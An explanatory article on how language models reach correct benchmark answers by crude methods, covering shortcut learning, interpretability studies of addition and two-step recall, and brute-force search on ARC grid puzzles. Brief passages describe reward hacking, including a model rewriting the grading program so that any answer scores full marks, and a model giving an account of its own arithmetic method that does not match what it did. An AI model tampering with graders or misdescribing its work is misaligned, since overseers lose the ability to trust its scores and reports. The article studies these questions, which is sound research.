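# How language models reach correct answers by crude methods, and what a correct answer shows

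## What it means to solve a task by a crude method

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, and can therefore answer questions. Researchers measure its abilities with a benchmark, a set of problems with known answers, by counting how many it gets right. The count doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Often it used a method that the benchmark's designers did not have in mind, such as guessing and checking, going through every possibility, combining rough rules of thumb, or matching an accidental pattern in the questions. Some of these methods are sound and others work only by luck, so a correct answer can be strong evidence of an ability or almost none, depending on the method.

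Suppose three students try to solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0. The first uses the quadratic formula. Since 7² − 4 × 12 = 1, x is (7 + 1)/2 = 4 or (7 − 1)/2 = 3. The second uses the same formula but loses a minus sign and gets −4 and −3. The third has forgotten the formula, so she tries x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, finds that the left side equals 6, 2, 0 and 0, and writes down 3 and 4. A teacher who looks only at the final answers will mark the second student wrong but give full marks to both the student who used the formula and the one who tried numbers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a quadratic equation in the same way to describe how benchmarks treat language models.

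If the 12 is changed to 11, the formula gives (7 ± √5)/2, roughly 2.38 and 4.62, with hardly any extra work. The student who tries whole numbers gets 1, −1, −1 and 1 for x = 2, 3, 4 and 5, and larger numbers give values further from zero. Her earlier answer was correct, but it was a poor guide to how she would do on the next equation.

### The terms

Final-answer scoring compares the last line of a solution with a reference answer and ignores the rest, as the teacher did. It is easy to apply, and most benchmarks in science and mathematics rely on it. The comparison usually doesn't require an exact match. Ren and colleagues, for instance, accept a number within 5% of the reference and any formula algebraically equal to it. Under that rule, 4.6 could pass for the larger root of the altered equation, and a few more minutes of trying decimals would have found it.

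The intended reasoning is the ability or line of argument that a task's author meant to test, including any alternative the author would accept. A crude method is a rougher, or just different, way of reaching the answer. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that is often right but not guaranteed to be, such as the rule that equations in school exercises have small whole numbers as roots. Brute force means trying candidates one after another until one fits. A shortcut replaces the step the task was meant to test. These labels overlap. The student who tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 used brute force and relied on a heuristic to decide where to begin. She also took a shortcut if the exercise was meant to test the formula, but not if the teacher only wanted the roots.

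A crude method can still be valid. A quadratic equation has at most two roots, so a student who finds two different ones by trying numbers can stop looking, and her solution is a complete proof once she states that fact. A cubic equation can have three roots, so after finding two she would still have to check for a third. Brute force is as good as any other argument when the search covers every candidate that matters, but it is a guess when it stops at the first candidate that fits even though others might fit too. Brute force can also be very powerful. Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recalls that people in the 1990s found it hard to imagine brute-force search beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

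A model's chain of thought is the text it writes on the way to its answer, which reads like a student's working. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt led them to write one, either by including worked examples or just by telling them to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The first was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. A chain of thought can show whether a model used the formula or tried numbers only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer, and it may not be.

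### Recall, alternative methods and tampering

A model may recall an answer that appeared with the question in its training text. A new question of the same kind can reveal this. A student who has memorised the answer "3 and 4" can't solve x² − 7x + 10 = 0, but one who tries whole numbers soon finds 2 and 5. Recall and crude methods can overlap, because a model can recall a likely answer and then check it against the question, which is already a crude method of a sort. For some questions, such as naming the capital of Mongolia, recall is the intended reasoning, and Ren and colleagues advise against looking for shortcuts in subjects where the questions test retrieval.

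A model can also reach a correct answer by a valid alternative method. Someone may notice that 3 and 4 add up to 7 and multiply to 12, and solve the equation by rewriting it as (x − 3)(x − 4) = 0. Few teachers would object, though this solution never uses the formula. Ren and colleagues allow for such cases in their definition of solution hacking, their name for a correct answer that a model gets by a shortcut at the step under test. Whether a solution that departs from the reference solution is a hack depends on the role of the technique. Testing candidate roots is legitimate where trial is an accepted method and the search covers the whole space, but it is a shortcut where the task called for a derivation. To classify a solution, we therefore need to know the purpose of the task, which is rarely clear from the wording of the problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos,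 Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations about it.

Finally, a model might tamper with the grader instead of solving the problem. If it can run programs, it might change the one that does the marking so that any answer earns full marks. The student who tries numbers still finds the correct roots, whereas changing the marks does not help anyone find them. The usual wider term is reward hacking, which covers any behaviour that earns a high score through a loophole in how the score works. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris so that it would never lose, which involved no tampering but was not good play either. A crude method, by contrast, produces a correct answer, and the only doubt is about what that answer shows about the model.

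### From a correct answer to an ability

Solving a task is different from having the ability the task was meant to test, but the two are easy to confuse. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis from the University of Oxford, notes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general abilities, for example by treating a good score on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability to reason mathematically. Psychologists have the same problem with tests for people, and they use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. One approach, which *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces to Messick in 1989 and to later work by Kane, focuses on the evidence and assumptions that justify reading a score as a sign of the ability.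 Crude methods especially threaten the assumption that little besides the ability could have produced the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that factors unrelated to the ability are hard to detect because they can help or hinder. For example, whole-number roots help a student who cannot use the quadratic formula, while unfamiliar notation might confuse a student who can.

People disagree about how much a crude method matters when the answer is correct. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than to explain their successes away. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, is useful even though nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on. But she wants the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust a model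 outside the fields where they can check its output. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. These positions conflict less than they seem to. People can use an answer they have checked whatever method produced it, but to rely on the next answer without checking it, they have to infer something about the model from its answers so far.

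Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes that inference explicit. Suppose that before seeing any answers one puts the probability that a model has the ability at 0.5. A model with the ability answers correctly 95% of the time and slips in the remaining 5%. A model without it can still be right by a shortcut, with probability s. After one correct answer,

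P(ability, given a correct answer) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + s × 0.5).

If the shortcut succeeds 5% of the time (s = 0.05), the probability that the model has the ability is 0.475/0.5, or 0.95. If it succeeds 40% of the time, the probability is 0.475/0.675, or about 0.70. At s = 0.95 the probability stays at 0.5, so the correct answer gives no evidence of the ability. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that lowering s can matter more than making the able model more reliable. With s at 0.40, making the able model infallible would raise the probability only from 0.70 to 0.71, while a question that lowers s to 0.05 would raise it to 0.95. The calculation simplifies by treating the ability as something a model either has or lacks. It does not assume that able models avoid shortcuts, since even a mathematician who knows the formula may try small numbers before using it.

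Whether asking more questions helps depends on what the 40% represents. If it is the chance of a lucky guess, independent on each question, then ten correct answers in a row raise the probability that the student has the ability above 0.999, because such a long lucky streak is so unlikely. If it is instead the chance that the whole exercise sheet has whole-number roots, a student who tries whole numbers gets either everything right or almost nothing. Ten correct answers are then as likely without the ability as one was, and the probability cannot rise above 0.70, however long the sheet is. If the able student's slips are independent, it even drops to 0.60 after ten questions, because each question gives her another chance to slip, while the shortcut works every time on such a sheet.

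Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) that had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. It could have done so by at least three rules: going by shape, going by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on more pictures of the same sort, however many, could not have shown which rule it used. When the experimenters put the stars and moons in other places, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to go by location.

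It helps to alter the question so that the intended reasoning still works but a suspected shortcut does not, as when the equation has 11 in place of 12. The probability that the student has the ability starts at 0.70, as before. If a student without the ability has a 5% chance of getting the altered equation right by some other route, a correct answer raises that probability to about 0.98, and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.11. However, the tester has to suspect the right shortcut. A student could get close to 4.62 without any formula by trying decimals between 4 and 5, and a tester who had considered only whole numbers would credit her with an ability she had not used.

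### Early cases

The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904 and that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports alternating tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody present did. Shown numerals on cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. For sums, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 once they knew it. Tests with large blinders showed that the cue was visual. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The questioners were unintentionally jerking their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the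 right number, and Hans stopped at the jerk. With von Osten's smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Anyone who had counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signal.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined programs that judge whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, and a program can get this right with the heuristic of answering yes whenever all the words of the conclusion occur in the premise. The same heuristic wrongly gives yes for "The actor was paid by the judge". In the standard training set, it gave the right answer on 2,158 examples and the wrong one on 261. The researchers wrote a new test, HANS, in which half the items break this heuristic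 or one of two related ones. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on the standard test. On the items that break the heuristics, BERT and three other programs mostly stayed below 10%, where guessing would give 50%; linguists who tried a sample of the whole test scored 97%. The main fault lay in the training data, since most of the programs did very well after retraining with 30,000 added HANS-like examples, though BERT still failed on some sentence types that the added examples didn't include. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues collected similar cases under the name "shortcut learning". One network recognised cows by the grass around them, and another predicted pneumonia from X-rays partly by identifying the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result, though they grant that networks can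 have such abilities. How far such failures extend to current models is a separate question. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative findings, especially those on smaller models, may not hold for the newest ones.

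## Addition and two-step facts inside the model

Pfungst had to work out Clever Hans's method from the outside, by changing what the horse could see. Researchers with a copy of a language model can also read every number in its computation, change some of them and see what happens to the answer. They have done this mostly for questions that a model answers without a chain of thought, such as 36 + 59 or the capital of the state containing Dallas. The obvious intended methods are to carry the one in the sum and to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but both questions can also be solved more crudely.

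### Finding the parts that matter

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or numbers) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers (32 in Llama3-8B). In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and then neurons process each position separately. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the list at a position and adds a fixed pattern to that list, scaled by the activation. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to score every possible next token, and it normally outputs one with a high score.

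To find out which parts of a model it uses for arithmetic, researchers run it on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" but replace one part's activation with its activation on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model then gives 158 a lower score or 38 a higher one, the answer depends on that part. Researchers can also switch a part off by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. A neuron might be active during subtraction without affecting the answer, so observing its activity is not enough to show that the model uses it.

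### Rules of thumb in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used these techniques on four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Llama3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The prompts asked the models to add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers from 0 to 300, with results that fit into one token. In Llama3-8B, their main focus, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the final position, and neurons in the upper half of the layers then produce the answer. Researchers call these heads and neurons a circuit. When the team replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the upper layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough.

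The team then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 171. Other neurons respond when a number or the result leaves a certain remainder on division, or when it matches a digit pattern, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units. Some respond when the two numbers are equal, and in subtraction some of these raise the score of 0. A program compared the prompts that activated a neuron most with those each rule predicts, and counted a match if they overlapped by at least 60%. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

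Vague rules like these can together determine an answer. For example, only 158 is between 150 and 180, ends in 8, and leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 9. The model combines such rules by adding scores rather than striking out candidates one by one. Each neuron raises some numbers' scores a little, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

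To check that the model depends on these rules, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The drop was limited partly because several other rules also support each answer. They then switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a given prompt, and accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. So at least in Pythia, the rules did not replace a tidier method that the model had learned earlier.

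With its bag of heuristics, Llama3-8B gets 97% of the additions and 84% of the multiplications right. The prompts it gets wrong have slightly more matching neurons than the ones it gets right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. Those neurons add a little less to the score of the correct answer. Accuracy can also be misleading, as the weaker models show. Pythia gets 4% of subtractions right but 75% of divisions. The division prompts ask only for the whole-number part of the result, which is 0 in half of them, so a model that always answered 0 would get about 50% right.

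Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the types of rule. A neuron that fits a human description 60% of the time may also do something else. Still, the results of the switching-off experiments would be hard to explain if the descriptions were badly wrong.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a single sum in more detail. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. A neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million "features" that more often respond to one recognisable thing. They then drew a graph of how the features affect one another as the model produces an answer.

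For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. In the first, which estimates the size of the sum, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which determines the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95. The last-digit path resembles the addition table that children memorise for one-digit numbers, but the method taught at school includes no such estimate of the sum's size.

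Together the two paths can give an exact answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one with a given last digit. If "near 92" means from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. If it means from 82 to 102, 85 is also a candidate. One way to combine the paths is to take the number with the right last digit that is closest to the estimate. This always gives the true sum if the estimate is off by less than 5, because any other number with the same last digit is at least 10 away from the true sum, and so more than 5 away from the estimate.

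This works only if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten turns 36 + 59 into 40 + 60 = 100, which is halfway between 95 and 105, the two closest numbers ending in 5. For 34 + 54 it gives 80, and the closest number ending in 8 is 78 instead of 88. Rounding to the nearest five always works, because it changes each number by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4. For 34 + 54 the estimate is 35 + 55 = 90, and the closest number ending in 8 is 88. Nothing suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku rounds to fives, but the example shows that combining an estimate with the last digit can be as exact as carrying.

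The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, since its explanations imitate those in its training text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the reply as incomplete rather than false. It is one of many cases in which a model misdescribes its method.

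The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, so the year's last digit again comes from adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When the team replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped with the citation.

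But the graph is a simplified account of one sum. The team got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those successes. The substitute features do not reproduce the original model exactly.

### Addition by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark offer a rival account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied Llama3.1-8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

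On this account, a model represents a number as a point on a line together with the positions of the hands on four dials. The hand on a dial with period T goes round once every T numbers, so for the number a its position is

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the dial with period 10, the hand for 36 points to 6 and the hand for 59 points to 9. To add the numbers, the model turns one hand forward by the angle of the other. The hand then points to 5, because 6 + 9 = 15, which is one full turn plus 5. On the dial with period 100, the same operation gives 95. This method is known as the "Clock" algorithm. A model could compute the new position of a hand from the old ones by multiplying and subtracting, using the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A line combined with a dial makes a helix.

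To test the account, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with a wrong first number and then inserted a representation of the right one. Inserting the model's own complete representation raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. A reconstruction that used only the line and the four dials raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. Removing the line and dials did about as much damage as removing the whole representation. A line and dials fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such influence, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result.

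These tests show that GPT-J relies on something very like the dials, but they do not show exactly how it adds with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step of the Clock algorithm, in which the model combines the hands for the two numbers into the hand for their sum. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the model uses. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models.

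The accounts may partly describe the same neurons. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to the important neurons rise and fall in waves, most often with the same four periods. A neuron that responds only near the top of a wave with period 10 responds to one last digit, which is one of the rules in the bag of heuristics. If the wave has period 100, the neuron responds to a range of results. A model could also use the dials for the two jobs that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, taking the rough size of the sum from the dial with period 100 and the last digit from the dial with period 10. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the first dial, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but they are 36 degrees apart on the second. Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as only part of a more complex mechanism. Researchers still disagree about whether one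 procedure computes the sum or many separate rules each contribute to it.

### A heuristic or an unfamiliar algorithm?

A neuron that raises the score of every result from 150 to 180 implements a heuristic, and so does a path that only estimates a sum. Combining heuristics can still produce an algorithm that guarantees the right answer. If one path gives the exact last digit and another always estimates the sum to within 4, together they determine the correct sum every time, as carrying does. Whether a model has such an algorithm depends on how large the errors in its estimates get across all pairs of numbers, which the graph of one sum cannot show. Llama3-8B gets about 3% of additions up to 300 wrong, but people who carry also make mistakes, so these errors alone do not show whether the model has such an algorithm.

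A bigger difference is how far the methods extend. Carrying works column by column, so a person who can add two-digit numbers this way can also add twenty-digit numbers, given paper and time. An estimate and a last digit don't determine the digits in between. For 3,648 + 5,917 = 9,565, a last digit of 5 and an estimate good to within 50 still leave about ten candidates, so a model would need further tables or dials. A correct answer to 36 + 59 is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can do 47 + 38, but weak evidence that it can add four-digit numbers. The crude method hardly matters to someone who only wants to add two-digit numbers.

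It is unclear how much of this applies to the large models of 2026. The largest model of known size in the three studies has 70 billion parameters, and the researchers traced answers that the models gave immediately. A reasoning model can write out the columns and carry in the ordinary way. Models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, represents each digit as a separate token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must need extra steps to combine the digits.

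### Questions that join two facts

Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas normally requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But texts about Dallas often mention Austin, so a model trained on them could learn a direct link between the two cities and answer "Austin" without first identifying the state.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test whether the route through Texas affected the answer, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. If it had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have changed its answer.

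Earlier evidence on a wider range of questions was more mixed. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle term is Stevie Wonder. They found substantial evidence that models recall the middle term internally, but on average only moderate evidence that they then use it to reach the answer. Larger models were better at recalling the middle term but not at using it.

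When a question's subject and answer often occur together in text, a model may have a direct link between them. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, checked 3,000 questions that chain two to four facts and found that the subject and answer occurred together somewhere in Wikipedia for more than two thirds of them. An extreme case is the question "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?" Twitter and the United States occur together more than 35,000 times, so a model can answer correctly without knowing who runs the company.

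Ju and colleagues then compared the neurons that matter most in GPT-J for a chained question with those that matter for its separate steps. The overlap was smaller when subject and answer often occur together, as expected if the model skips steps, but the difference was too slight (2.9% against 3.4%) to be more than weak evidence. Editing one of the facts gives a clearer test. Suppose researchers adjust a model's weights so that it names France instead of Japan as the host of the next Olympic Games, then ask which continent will host them. The model should answer Europe if it works out the continent from the country, but it will still answer Asia if it links the Games directly to Asia. In GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of the failures after such edits to direct links. Switching off the neurons behind those links made the failures less common.

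### Tests without direct links

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to build a test, SOCRATES, without direct links between subject and answer. They dropped every question whose subject and answer occurred together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the training texts that most companies keep private. They also gave each model the question with the subject blanked out, for example by asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the birth year of an unnamed person. If a model got both versions right, they excluded the question from that model's score, since a guess would explain the answer. The score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knew both separate facts. Models were not allowed to write down the middle term first.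 The test has 7,232 questions, and the team ran it on 41 models.

On Yang and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o 7.6%. On a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but none of the precautions, the models' scores were about three times as high on average. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes this as a drop in performance when shortcuts are removed and concludes that much of the apparent ability is illusory. However, Yang and colleagues removed questions and tightened the scoring without cutting any link inside a model, so part of the drop could have other causes. For example, people who never appear in the same document as the answer may be more obscure, and a model may recall facts about them less firmly even if it gets each one right when asked separately.

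Accuracy also varied widely with the type of middle term. When it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. Years are the middle term in 96% of the SOCRATES questions and countries in only 2%, partly because the filter removed most questions of some types. The overall average of about 8% therefore mainly reflects questions with a year as the middle term, and the high scores for countries come from at most 166 questions.

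OLMo 7B, a small model, provides good evidence that recall through a middle term does occur. Its developers have published its training text in order, so Yang and colleagues could verify that the model had never seen the subject and answer of a question together. It learned both facts for 110 questions and answered 13 of these correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those 13 cases, it had learned the separate facts first. A direct link from subject to answer can't explain these correct answers, but the model rarely combined the facts.

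Models do far better when they can write out the middle term. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8% on SOCRATES, compared with 7.6% without one. The order of the layers partly explains this. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Biran and others in which models often identified the middle term too late. When the experimenters fed the result from a later layer back into an earlier one, many of the wrong answers became right. Writing out the middle term helps in a similar way, because the term then passes through all the layers again as part of the text. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the higher layers also often fail to use a middle term even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

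A model may also use something between a chain of facts and a direct link. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that a model recalls facts both layer by layer and across the words of the question, and that each kind of recall makes the other more likely. The words processed so far can then suggest likely final answers at the end of the question. Such an answer would depend partly on the middle term and partly on looser associations.

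### Larger models in 2026

*ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests of much larger models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, these three models combined up to three facts with at least 94% accuracy. When they had to recall the facts, they got only 37–64% of two-step questions right, although they knew every fact involved, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. These scores can't be compared with those on SOCRATES because the questions differ. With invented names, a model can't have memorized a direct link between subject and answer. A test of recall has to use real names, so memorized links could inflate its scores unless the testers screen for them.

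Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, says which other people were born in the same years, and asks for the birth year of one of those others. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included about 500 tokens of background text. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron scored high when the facts were in the prompt, which suggests that the largest models do not share this weakness, though the two tests differ in more than model size.

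Accuracy alone does not show whether DeepSeek or Kimi uses the middle fact when it answers correctly from memory. The experiments that tried to separate the two routes inside a model used GPT-J, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024 or earlier. Researchers would have to repeat something like the swap of Texas for California to find out which route a larger model uses.

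## Grid puzzles solved by search and by unintended rules

Outsiders cannot trace the computation inside most commercial models, but on some tasks a solver can state its method in a form that people can read and test. In coloured-grid puzzles, the method is a rule, which the solver can write as a program for a computer to run or as a sentence for a person to judge.

### The puzzle format

In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 puzzles meant to test how well a person or program copes with problems it could not have prepared for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The puzzles require only ideas that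 small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and no language or schooling.

Here is a made-up puzzle, simpler than most, in which each grid is a single row:

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, red, grey, red, red | grey |
| Example 2 | blue, green, yellow | green |
| Example 3 | orange, orange, orange, yellow, orange, orange, orange | yellow |
| New grid | cyan, grey, blue | ? |

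The rule is to keep only the middle cell, so the answer is a single grey cell. "Keep the rarest colour" fits examples 1 and 3 but not example 2, where all the colours are equally rare. ARC scores only the final grid, and every cell has to be right.

### Searching for a program that fits

A program can find the rule by brute force. A programmer gives it some simple operations, such as mirroring a grid, removing its end cells or keeping its rarest colour. The program tries each operation, and then each sequence of operations, on the first grid of every example, and keeps any that produce all the second grids. Removing the two end cells once solves example 2 but leaves three cells in example 1. Removing them until one cell is left solves all three examples, so the program does the same to the new grid and gets grey.

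The two best programs in the first ARC competition, in 2020, worked much like this. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) describes them as searches for a sequence of hand-made grid operations that reproduces the examples. The winner, icecuber, had 142 operations, which allow 20,164 sequences of two, about 2.9 million of three, and about 407 million of four, so this kind of search is practical mainly when a short sequence is enough.

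Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that Icecuber, the winning program in 2020, solved about 20% of the 100 hidden puzzles, while no entry that relied on neural networks scored above 1%. At least one of the 2020 entries solved each of 49% of the puzzles. Two people who had tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) conclude that nearly half of the hidden puzzles might be solvable by exhaustive search, without the abstract reasoning that ARC was meant to test. A person supplied some abstract reasoning to Icecuber by choosing its 142 operations.

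In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt replaced the hand-made operations with a language model. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the examples and had it write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle. His system ran every program on the examples, had GPT-4o revise the most promising failures, and chose its answers by how well the programs reproduced the examples. It solved 43% of a set of 100 unpublished puzzles and 42% of 400 published ones. When GPT-4o had to produce the finished grid directly, in one attempt, it solved 5% and 9% respectively.

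### What repeated sampling with a checker measures

The same model thus scored 5% or 43% depending on how people used it. Suppose it has a probability p of writing a correct program in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the probability p that a single attempt produces a correct program is 0.001, then 2,048 attempts include a correct program 87% of the time. If p is 0.00001, they include one only 2% of the time. A score from repeated sampling therefore roughly measures how many puzzles the model writes a correct program for at least once in k attempts, where the checker can also identify that program.

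This is weaker than being able to solve the puzzle, but it is still evidence of some ability. There are so many possible ten-line programs that random typing would almost never produce the right one. If GPT-4o produces it once in a thousand attempts, it has ruled out nearly all of the wrong ones. The checker has to reject the wrong programs that remain, and it too can fail. Without example 2, a program that keeps the rarest colour would pass every test in the made-up puzzle but find no single answer for the new grid.

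Greenblatt also measured how accuracy changed with the number of programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which gives the number per puzzle as 2,048, describes accuracy as rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. This would follow if the puzzles' values of p were spread evenly over the powers of ten, because each doubling would then bring a similar number of new puzzles within reach. Chollet and colleagues estimated in 2024 that scoring 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle. That implies a gain of just under three points per doubling and a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

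For this reason, Chollet and colleagues argue that a score now describes a method together with its computing budget, not the method alone. ARC Prize adds that people solve the puzzles differently, by seeing a handful of possible rules and checking those. *MADIL* (2025), which proposes a more efficient search, likens mass generation by a language model to brute force. The objection is to what people infer about the model from the score, not to using answers that a reliable checker has confirmed. It applies equally to a word puzzle that a model solves by trying every possibility.

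### Puzzles designed to resist search

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) recounts that the designers removed or reworked puzzles that brute-force search could solve too easily. Most of the new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and put each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the last one went. Each further step multiplies the number of sequences to try, by 142 with icecuber's operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, the designers also made the right answers harder to tell from plausible wrong ones, so the new puzzles weaken the checker as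 well as the search.

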